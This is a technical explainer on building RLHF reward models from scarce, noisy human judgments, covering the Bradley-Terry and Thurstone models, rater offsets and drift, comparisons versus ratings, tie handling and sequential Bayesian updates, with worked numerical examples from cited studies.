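# Learning reward models from few, noisy human preferences: adaptive comparisons, ratings and unreliable raters

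## How raters' choices become a reward model

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a single number for how good the output is. Developers use it to train AI systems towards qualities that nobody has a formula for, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People can recognise these qualities, so developers pay them to judge samples of output and fit the reward model to their judgments. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and RLHF later became a standard stage in training language models.

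The raters who make these judgments are usually paid non-experts, and they often disagree. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, its instruction-following language model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. Each judgment also takes working time, so the practical problem is to train an accurate reward model from a limited number of answers, many of which are wrong.

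### One label, from prompt to loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

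That choice is one comparison. The standard format records the prompt, the preferred output and the other output, but not the rater's reasons. Raters could instead score each output, say from 1 to 5, but RLHF typically relies on comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Suppose this model gives GPT-4's answer 1.4 and the other answer 0.4. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns the difference of 1.0 into a predicted probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The loss for this label is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31.

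Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over all the labels. Each label pushes on the difference with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. That strength is 0.27 in this case, and would have been 0.73 if the rater had chosen the other way. A rater's mistake therefore pushes hardest where the model was most confident of the right order.

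Developers often collect several comparisons at once. The InstructGPT raters ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt together.

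The AI system then produces outputs for new prompts, the finished reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the system's earlier behaviour limits how much the system can gain from outputs that the reward model overrates.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The step from a difference to a probability rests on an assumption about raters, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write sA and sB for the scores of outputs A and B, meaning their unobserved quality, and call sA − sB the gap. The Bradley-Terry model is then

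P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

| Gap | Chance that a rater prefers A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B | Most information the answer can hold, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points.

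An older version uses the normal distribution. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a 1927 psychology paper, Thurstone started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one. He treated a specimen's perceived excellence as fluctuating around a typical value. The chance of preferring A is then Φ((sA − sB)/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the standard deviation of the difference in perceived excellence. With d at 1.81, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, gaps of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.71 and 0.86. These are close enough to the Bradley-Terry figures that the choice of curve seldom matters much at ordinary gaps.

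The source of the randomness matters more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula. Every output has a fixed true score, and each rater adds a personal bias to each output and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and if it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's model. The randomness here comes from differences between people, whereas Thurstone started with fluctuation within one person. A dataset with a single answer per pair is equally consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to distinguish an inconsistent rater from a consistent one with unusual tastes.

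Each pair of outputs is normally judged only once. A reward model's training set typically has about N/2 comparisons for N outputs, because each output appears in one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models on more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. One comparison per output is too few to estimate a separate score for each, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. An answer about one pair then also shifts the scores of similar outputs.

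Comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Raters usually compare outputs for the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the labels equally well. The labels therefore give no direct reason to rank a poem with a score of 2 above a recipe with a score of 1. Developers set the zero point by convention, and the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that answers written by raters had an average score of 0. The unit is also a convention, since a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 only because the formula fixes the amount of noise. If one rater chooses consistently, the comparisons alone can't show whether the gaps are large or the rater is reliable.

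A developer also learns little from one answer. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and only if both options were equally likely beforehand. If one option had a probability of 0.88, the limit falls to 0.53 bits. A full ranking of nine outputs enters the dataset as 36 comparisons but provides at most 18.5 bits rather than 36, because nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders.

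### Uncertainty that labels remove, and randomness that stays

Even these limits are generous, because each answer is partly random. Suppose many independent raters compare a pair in which A scores 1 higher than B. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.7 after 10 answers, 0.23 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000. The uncertainty that shrinks with more answers is called epistemic, and it reflects a lack of knowledge about the scores. However many labels are collected, the next rater will still choose B with a probability of 0.27. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual statistical model, in which all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the rater's answer and the reward model's scores have only epistemic uncertainty.

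*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inconsistent labelling and epistemic uncertainty to outputs unlike those in the training data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification in general, recommends collecting more labelled examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example when aleatoric uncertainty dominates. For preference data, measuring more could be as simple as recording which rater gave each answer, because some disagreement that looks random in a pooled dataset may be a stable difference between two raters.

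Some disagreement between raters will remain, especially when two outputs are similar in quality. Such pairs are common in RLHF because both outputs often come from the same system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If raters answer independently and all have the same probability of choosing A in any given pair, this agreement rate means that a perfect predictor would match a single rater's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses, and 84% if all pairs are equally hard. A reward model that predicts 75% of new human choices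 may therefore be well below the limit or very close to it.

A model can still learn the scores from partly random answers, though the randomness makes learning harder. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the trend of improvement with scale persisted but was slightly less clean. The researchers hypothesize that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. In another simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced the choice probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The more comparisons were altered, the further the learned behaviour fell short of the best possible. The researchers see this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. But their procedure made the choices nearly even regardless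 of the scores, whereas a near-even split is correct when two outputs really are about equally good.

Reward models also make a systematic error when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because the model converges on the nearest set of choices that does. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) tested this on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when the formula held and 0.066 when it did not. They attribute the extra error to the mismatch between the formula and the choices.

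### Independent, drifting and shared noise

Whether more labels help also depends on how one rater's mistakes relate to the next. Three kinds of rater noise behave quite differently.

Noise is independent when a mistake on one answer doesn't make mistakes on other answers more likely. A rater who means to click on the left output but clicks on the right one has made an independent error. Such errors cancel out as labels accumulate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the model predicts that 5% of answers will be wrong even when the gap in reward between the two outputs is enormous, where plain Bradley-Terry would predict almost none.

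Noise drifts when a rater's reliability or criteria change over time. For example, a rater might check every factual claim on Monday but prefer the longer answer by Friday. Averaging the two days' labels gives a score that matches neither standard, and adding more labels from Friday moves it further from Monday's. Some changes of mood cancel out in comparisons. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the difference between them stays about the same. A rater who only becomes more lenient therefore does more harm to ratings than to comparisons.

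Noise is shared when several raters tend to make the same mistake on the same item. Suppose that in the South African example the long, polite answer had named the wrong president. Raters who did not know the right name, and did not look it up, would probably have preferred it anyway, and ten of them would have looked like strong evidence. Ten correlated raters provide less evidence than ten independent ones, and adding more of the same kind only makes the developer more certain of a wrong gap. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and gaps in moral judgment among the possible causes of systematic error. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments unless prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen split the group.

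The Bradley-Terry loss treats each label as an independent draw whose probability depends on a fixed gap between two responses' rewards. It has no term for drift in raters' judgments or for errors that raters share, so a fitted reward model can show a small standard error even when either one is distorting its scores.

### What sample efficiency counts

A method of collecting judgments is sample-efficient if it needs fewer resources than the alternative to reach a given accuracy. The comparison is meaningless without definitions of both accuracy and resources.

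Accuracy usually means the share of comparisons kept out of the training data that the reward model predicts correctly. In simulations, where the true scores are known, researchers can use a stricter test. Pukdee and colleagues count the share of pairs that the model puts in the true order. If the true scores in every pair differed by 1, a model with a perfect ordering would get 100% on this second test and 73% on the first.

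Reducing the number of labels, the raters' time or the money spent doesn't necessarily reduce the other two. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier experiments but used less than ten times as much human time, because their raters judged clips of one or two seconds instead of whole sequences of behaviour. An average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 answers behind one set of robot experiments amount to roughly 35 to 60 minutes of work. Conversely, a selection rule that halves the number of labels saves no time if the pairs it picks take twice as long to read. The money spent also depends on the rate of pay and the cost of recruiting and training raters, so a count of labels doesn't show how much more a specialist's label costs than a novice's.

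The source of the labels matters as much as their number. Christiano and colleagues also ran their robot tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Unlike this rater, people misclick, get tired and share misconceptions with colleagues, so a method that needs 700 fewer simulated answers could reduce the number needed from people by much more or much less.

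## Comparisons and ratings as ways to ask

A developer with limited rater time has to decide what kind of question to ask before deciding which outputs to ask about. Raters can compare two outputs or rate each one on a fixed scale. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, partly because they remove a source of error that can dominate ratings.

### How a rater's offset cancels

Write a rating as the sum of three parts:

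rating = score + rater's offset + noise

The offset is a rater's tendency to give high or low numbers, and it is the same for every output they rate. The noise varies with each rating. Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and all these errors are independent.

If one rater judges output A and another judges output B, the difference between their ratings is the true gap plus the two raters' offsets and the noise in each rating. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. If the same rater judges both, the offset cancels and the variance falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With a true gap of 1 point and normally distributed errors, two raters put the outputs in the right order 74% of the time, and a single rater does so 92% of the time.

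A rater's tendency to score everything too high or too low by a fixed amount can't affect a comparison, because the same person always judges both outputs. Two ratings from one person have the same advantage, but ratings of two outputs may come from different people.

When different people rated A and B, a developer can recover part of the advantage by centring, which means subtracting each rater's average from that rater's ratings. Suppose each rater has also rated ten other outputs, drawn at random from a pool whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the average of these ratings removes the rater's offset but adds the error in the average, which has a variance of (1 + 0.25)/10 = 0.125. The difference between two centred ratings then has a variance of 2 × (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.75, much closer to 0.5 than to 2.5. If both raters had rated the same ten outputs, the variance would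 be 0.55. If each had rated only one other output, it would be 3.0, which is worse than not centring.

Centring also works only if raters have seen comparable outputs. If one rater saw only a weak system's outputs, that rater's low average reflects the system's quality, and subtracting it hides that the system is weak. Centring doesn't correct for raters who spread their ratings more widely than others, or for offsets that change over time.

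Large offsets occur in practice. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models expressed the emotion of sentences in emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers each rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences from 1 to 5. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. If the first rater had judged one model and the second rater another, their offsets alone would have produced a difference of about 1.5 points, more than four times the gap between the best and worst models.

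Sadab and Sakhawat first reported correlations between raters of 0.17 to 0.18, which they described as low but positive agreement. A correlation stays the same if one rater adds a point to every rating, so it can't detect such offsets. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which does account for offsets and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.039.

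The study collected no comparisons, but they probably would not have fixed this dataset's problems. One rater gave 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, while another showed no clear preference for length. A preference like the one for emojis favours one output in a pair over the other, so subtracting one output's score from the other's does not remove it. Dropping a single rater changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three.

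### What ratings add

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, since a choice among five levels provides up to 2.32 bits and a choice between two outputs provides up to 1 bit. The rater also reads only one output, which saves time when outputs are long.

Ratings also show whether both outputs are bad. Suppose both answers to the question about South Africa's president give the wrong name. A comparison would still produce a winner, and the Bradley-Terry model would treat the pair just as it treats two excellent answers. Ratings of 1 and 2 would show that neither answer is good enough. For the same reason, ratings make it possible to compare outputs written for different prompts, which comparisons within each prompt can't do.

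Raters rarely use the whole scale evenly, so their ratings provide less information than the scale allows. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated a small language model's answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers received more than 4.

Comparisons lose information in another way, because they show which output is better but not by how much. Suppose people compare two outputs by rating each in their heads, with the same noise as before, and reporting which is higher. If the scores are nearly equal, about 1.6 comparisons estimate the gap as precisely as one pair of ratings from the same rater. If the true gap is 2 points, it takes about 44 comparisons, because nearly all of them have the same result.

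### When comparing gives the smaller error

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue that comparisons can be less noisy than ratings because people don't compare two items by privately rating each one and subtracting. If people did, a comparison could never contain more information than the two ratings behind it. Shah and colleagues also worked out how much less noisy comparisons need to be for comparing to be better than rating.

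Their theorem concerns d items and a large number n of answers. In the rating design, raters judge every item equally often, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σc. In the comparison design, they judge every pair equally often, with normal noise of standard deviation σo added to the gap. All scores lie between −B and B. For each design, Shah and colleagues take the best possible estimation method and ask how large its expected squared error per item is in the worst case:

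- Ratings: dσc²/n
- Comparisons: between 0.0008κ × dσo²/n and (5/κ²) × dσo²/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. κ shrinks as the range of scores grows relative to the noise, because comparisons between very unequal items have predictable outcomes.

The factor d/n appears in every expression and cancels. Therefore, for any number of items or answers, comparisons are certain to be better if 5σo²/κ² < σc², and ratings are certain to be better if 0.0008κσo² > σc².

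These limits are too far apart to show which format is better in a real case. With B and σo both equal to 1, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if ratings are more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and an advantage for ratings only if they are less than about 1/240 as noisy. A standard large-sample approximation is more useful for items with nearly equal scores, and it implies that the two formats perform equally well when σc² is about 0.79σo².

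In the earlier example, σo² is 0.5, so the break-even value of σc² is about 0.39. If every rating comes from a different person, σc² is 1.25 and comparisons are about three times as efficient per answer. If centring removes the offsets completely, σc² is 0.25 and ratings are more efficient. So the choice between comparisons and ratings depends heavily on how well the developer can correct for offsets.

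Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise directly by collecting a few judgments in each format on items with known answers. They did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each one a number, then turned the numbers into orderings. The figures below come from a later paper on the same experiments, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

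| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
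| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for these two tasks the error is the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

Comparisons had lower error than ratings in six of the seven tasks, with the largest advantages in perceptual tasks such as judging areas and pitch. The exception was judging taglines, probably the closest of the seven to judging an AI system's writing. Some figures differ between versions of the paper. The 2014 version gives an error of 46% for rated distances, rather than 20%, and puts comparisons slightly ahead for taglines.

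The times in the table are for whole tasks, and the comparison version showed the items in pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task made five pairs, workers took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per rating. The large time savings may therefore be mostly because workers gave fewer answers in the comparison version.

### Studies that collected both formats

A fairer test has the same people judge the same items in both formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. The specialists judged 150 paintings on five aspects, including composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate the levels. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each genre.

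The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the panel's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Some experts also gave higher ratings overall than others despite the reference paintings, with averages ranging from 2.30 to 3.65.

However, the experts spent about 108 hours comparing and only 7 hours rating. The median time per judgment was similar, at 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per painting, but they made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings. For each aspect, an expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once, so much of the extra consistency could come from averaging.

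Zhao and colleagues also checked agreement on single judgments by converting each expert's ratings into orders for the same 612 pairs. Agreement was still modestly higher for comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.373, compared with 0.306 for converted ratings.

Comparisons may have no advantage over ratings per hour of expert time. In one study, one expert's comparisons took about 7.2 hours on average and had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons. Ratings from three experts took about 1.4 hours in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Both correlations are inflated, the three-expert one more so, because the panel includes the experts being tested. Still, the study gives no good reason to prefer comparisons when experts' time is the main constraint. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy,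 and its raters were trained specialists, unlike the non-experts who label most RLHF data.

Ratings and comparisons took nearly the same time per judgment in a much smaller study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* by Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Eight people answered ten questions in each of three formats. They took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate one caption from 1 to 5, 9.5 seconds to choose which of two image-caption pairs matched better, and 9.5 seconds to choose between two captions for the same image.

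Two raters agreed on 85% of the orders implied by their ratings, excluding ties. They agreed on 95% of choices between captions for different images and 90% of choices between captions for the same image. The 95% is partly due to easy questions, because the average gap between captions in that task was 2.57 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.16 for captions of the same image. With so few raters and questions, a few different answers would also have changed the result.

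Minni and colleagues then trained one model on 9,988 ratings and another on 9,988 comparisons, and the two models ranked new captions almost equally well. But the researchers had generated the comparisons from averages of several people's ratings. Such labels are less noisy than one person's direct choice, so the experiment doesn't test how well a model learns from comparisons that people make themselves.

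Raters can also agree less when they compare items than when they judge each one separately. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge AI-generated videos by comparing them and by marking each one as a pass or a fail on a specific criterion, such as physical plausibility. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.352 for comparisons and 0.494 for pass-or-fail labels. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, where a preference is ambiguous. A video with a visibly deformed hand fails whatever else it shows, but choosing between two such videos is much harder.

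The caption and video studies reached opposite results, and much of the difference may come from how far apart in quality the paired outputs were. Raters agree easily when one output is good and the other is terrible. RLHF pairs are often closer in quality, so results from easy pairs probably overstate how well raters will agree on RLHF pairs.

### When choices and ratings disagree

We have assumed so far that both formats measure the same score, but people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher, which psychologists call a preference reversal. In the classic laboratory case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. One explanation is that people weigh the prize more heavily when naming a price and the chance of winning more heavily when choosing.

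The same could happen with AI outputs. A rater who sees one answer alone might check whether it follows the instructions, while a rater who sees two side by side might mainly notice that one has more detail. In a case Bansal and colleagues describe, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one, but raters who scored answers individually marked it down because it was dense and did not seem to follow the instructions.

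Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from people on 500 pairs of answers. Raters could also call a pair equal, and two identical ratings counted as equal. The results were:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats had the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One format had a favourite and the other had the answers equal | 45.0% |
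| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements are ties in one format but not the other, and only 14.2% of all pairs were reversed. Among pairs where neither format produced a tie, however, about a third were reversed. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions would have matched on 33% of pairs, not far below the 40.6% observed.

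Some of these reversals would have occurred even if the format had no effect, because raters disagree anyway. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between choices and ratings, about the same as between different people's choices. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may not combine raters in the same way, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement could account for much of the 60%.

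It is also unclear whether the same people gave both kinds of answer. Zhao and colleagues say the labels came from the same raters, while Bansal and colleagues refer to "the annotators responsible for rankings" when they discuss the dense answer. To prove a reversal, researchers would need to have the same person judge the same pair several times in each format, then check whether answers change more often between formats than within one. In the painting study, experts who saw a pair again gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, so even specialists sometimes change their answers when the format stays the same.

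The choice of format can still affect which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new instructions, and people then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers, the win rate rose by 11.2 points with the comparison-trained model and by 5.3 points with the rating-trained one. When the judges rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The comparison-trained model's advantage thus disappeared under ratings, but the rating-trained model's small lead there is well within sampling error, so the results don't show that each model wins in its own format.

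Changing the question can also change the result, even when the format stays the same. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked 159 people to rank replies to personal problems twice, once by what the person seeking advice would want now and once by what would help in the longer term. Replies from a newly trained model ranked above the original model's for longer-term help, but the two were nearly level on immediate preference. A developer who asks only "Which is better?" leaves each rater to decide whether to judge immediate preference or longer-term help.

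### Ties, graded answers and best-worst choices

The formats differ in how much raters have to read and how much information each answer can convey. The amounts of information are upper limits, which assume that every possible answer is equally likely and that raters make no mistakes.

| Question | Outputs to read | Most information per answer, in bits | A fixed offset cancels | Can show that all the outputs are bad |
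|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2.32 | No | Yes |
| Comparison | 2 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Comparison with a tie option | 2 | 1.58 | Yes | No |
| Comparison with four grades | 2 | 2.00 | Yes | No |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 3.58 | Yes | No |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 4.58 | Yes | No |

A tie option lets raters say that they see no difference, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for such answers. Bansal and colleagues simply dropped them before training, which meant losing nearly half of GPT-3.5's comparisons. That wastes information, because a tie is evidence that the gap is small. Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model keeps ties by giving them their own probability:

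P(tie) = ν exp((sA + sB)/2) / [exp(sA) + exp(sB) + ν exp((sA + sB)/2)]

The parameter ν describes how readily raters declare a tie. If ν is 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when two outputs have equal scores, 24% when their scores differ by 2 and 12% when they differ by 4.

Raters differ in how readily they call a tie. In the painting study, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. A comparison cancels a rater's offset but not their threshold for a tie, so using the same ν for everyone would lead to wrong inferences from some raters' ties.

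In a graded comparison with four grades, raters say whether A is much better, A is slightly better, B is slightly better or B is much better. The extra grades reveal something about the size of the gap, which ordinary comparisons do poorly when the gap is large. But one rater's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", so graded comparisons share part of the problem with rating scales.

In a best-worst question, the rater sees several outputs and picks the best and the worst. With four outputs, this gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. However, the rater has to read all four outputs, and, as with the InstructGPT rankings, the comparisons are not independent. If the rater misreads the best output, up to three comparisons may be wrong.

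### Designs that mix formats

A developer can collect both comparisons, which are good at ordering similar outputs, and ratings, which show the overall level. A joint model uses one set of scores for both. It predicts each rating from the output's score plus the rater's offset, and each comparison from the difference between the two outputs' scores. The ratings fix the zero point and put outputs for different prompts on a common scale, while the comparisons improve the order within each prompt.

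Zhao and colleagues used a version of this approach. In each genre and aspect, they chose up to six reference paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They pulled the scores of these paintings towards their average ratings and used comparisons to place the other paintings around them. They ran the procedure with two scoring methods, a modified Elo system and Davidson's model. On the 1-to-5 scale, the results differed by an average of 0.16 points with the reference paintings and 0.28 without them. The reference paintings therefore made the scores depend less on the scoring method, but any error in their ratings would affect the results of both methods.

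Lian and colleagues collected only pass-or-fail labels and built comparison pairs from them. They treated every passing video as better than every failing one, even when their prompts differed. They also paired passing videos with each other as ties, using a loss that is lowest when both receive the same reward. This discourages the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high rewards, which a video generator could learn to exploit. They did not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

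Asking several kinds of questions can also reveal a problem that a single ranking would miss. The people who ranked Kumar and colleagues' new model higher for longer-term help also saw more potential harm in its replies. If they had given only rankings, training would have rewarded the model with no record of that concern.

A joint model still assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same score. If raters judge accuracy when they rate and level of detail when they compare, the model will blend the two into a score that is a poor measure of either. Before combining formats, a developer can have the same raters judge a small set of outputs both ways, repeating some judgments, and check that their choices and ratings disagree no more often than their repeated judgments do.

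## Updating beliefs about scores after each answer

Sequential Bayesian estimation assigns a probability to every possible value of the scores and revises those probabilities after each answer. The probabilities show which scores have plenty of evidence behind them and which are close to guesses, and a developer needs to know this to choose the next question well. In ordinary training, a developer collects a whole dataset and then fits one best estimate of each score, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

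### One update, worked through

The calculation starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities before the answer arrives. The likelihood is the chance that a rater would give that answer at each possible gap, which we can take from the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the posterior:

posterior(gap) = prior(gap) × P(answer | gap) / P(answer)

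P(answer) is the sum of the products over all possible gaps. Suppose the gap between outputs A and B is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two raters in a row choose A.

| Gap | Prior | Chance that a rater picks A | Prior × chance | After one answer for A | After a second answer for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
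| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

After the first answer, the products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the posterior. This posterior is the prior for the second answer. The new products add up to 0.57, which is the probability the developer would have given to a second choice for A after seeing the first.

If the second rater had chosen B, the probabilities would have been 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31. They don't return to a third each, because a split vote is more likely when the outputs are equally good.

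### The assumption behind the multiplication

The developer can validly reuse the same likelihoods for the second rater only if, for a given gap, one rater's answer doesn't change the probability of another's. This is called conditional independence. The probability of a set of answers given the gap is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the order of the answers doesn't matter, and the developer can discard old answers and keep only the posterior.

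Answers can still be correlated overall. After A was chosen once, the chance of it being chosen again rose from 0.50 to 0.57, because both choices depend on the same unknown gap. The assumption is that this gap explains all of the correlation.

After ten answers for A, the probability that the gap is 1 would rise to 0.98. The formula would give the same result even if nine of the raters had copied the first, although the ten answers would then contain no more information than one and the correct probability would still be 0.49.

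The update stays valid under adaptive selection as long as the choice of question depends only on earlier answers, because the posterior already accounts for those answers. Adaptive selection does complicate conventional confidence intervals, which describe how an estimate would vary if someone collected the data again. Liu and colleagues consider it largely an open problem to construct valid intervals when developers choose comparisons adaptively and raters differ.

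### Why the exact calculation fails

Updating beliefs about a single pair with three possible score gaps takes three multiplications per answer. With 20 outputs and three possible scores for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to update. If scores can take any value, the sum that normalizes the probabilities becomes an integral, and there is no simple formula for the updated beliefs when the prior is normal and the likelihood is logistic.

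Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, modelled a person's taste in news articles with only ten weights and still needed an approximation, called a particle filter, to update beliefs about them. They kept a sample of candidate weightings, gave more influence to those that had predicted the person's answer well, fitted a normal distribution to the result and drew new candidates from it. With about 40 people in each condition, this posterior predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers.

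The number of candidates a particle filter needs can grow very quickly with the number of parameters, and large reward models have billions. Even a normal distribution over 9 billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with 81 quintillion entries. Practical methods therefore track far fewer quantities and usually assume that the posterior has a simple shape.

### Normal distributions over scores

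The cheapest approximation gives each output its own normal distribution, with a mean m and a variance v. Let p be the predicted chance that a rater prefers A, which is the logistic function of mA − mB, and let D = 1 + p(1 − p)(vA + vB). When a rater chooses A, one standard approximate update is:

- A's mean rises by vA(1 − p)/D, and B's falls by vB(1 − p)/D.
- A's variance falls by vA²p(1 − p)/D, and B's by vB²p(1 − p)/D.

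If the scores of outputs A and B both start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one answer preferring A moves A's mean to 0.33 and B's to −0.33, and reduces both variances to 0.83. The developer stores only the mean and variance for each output.

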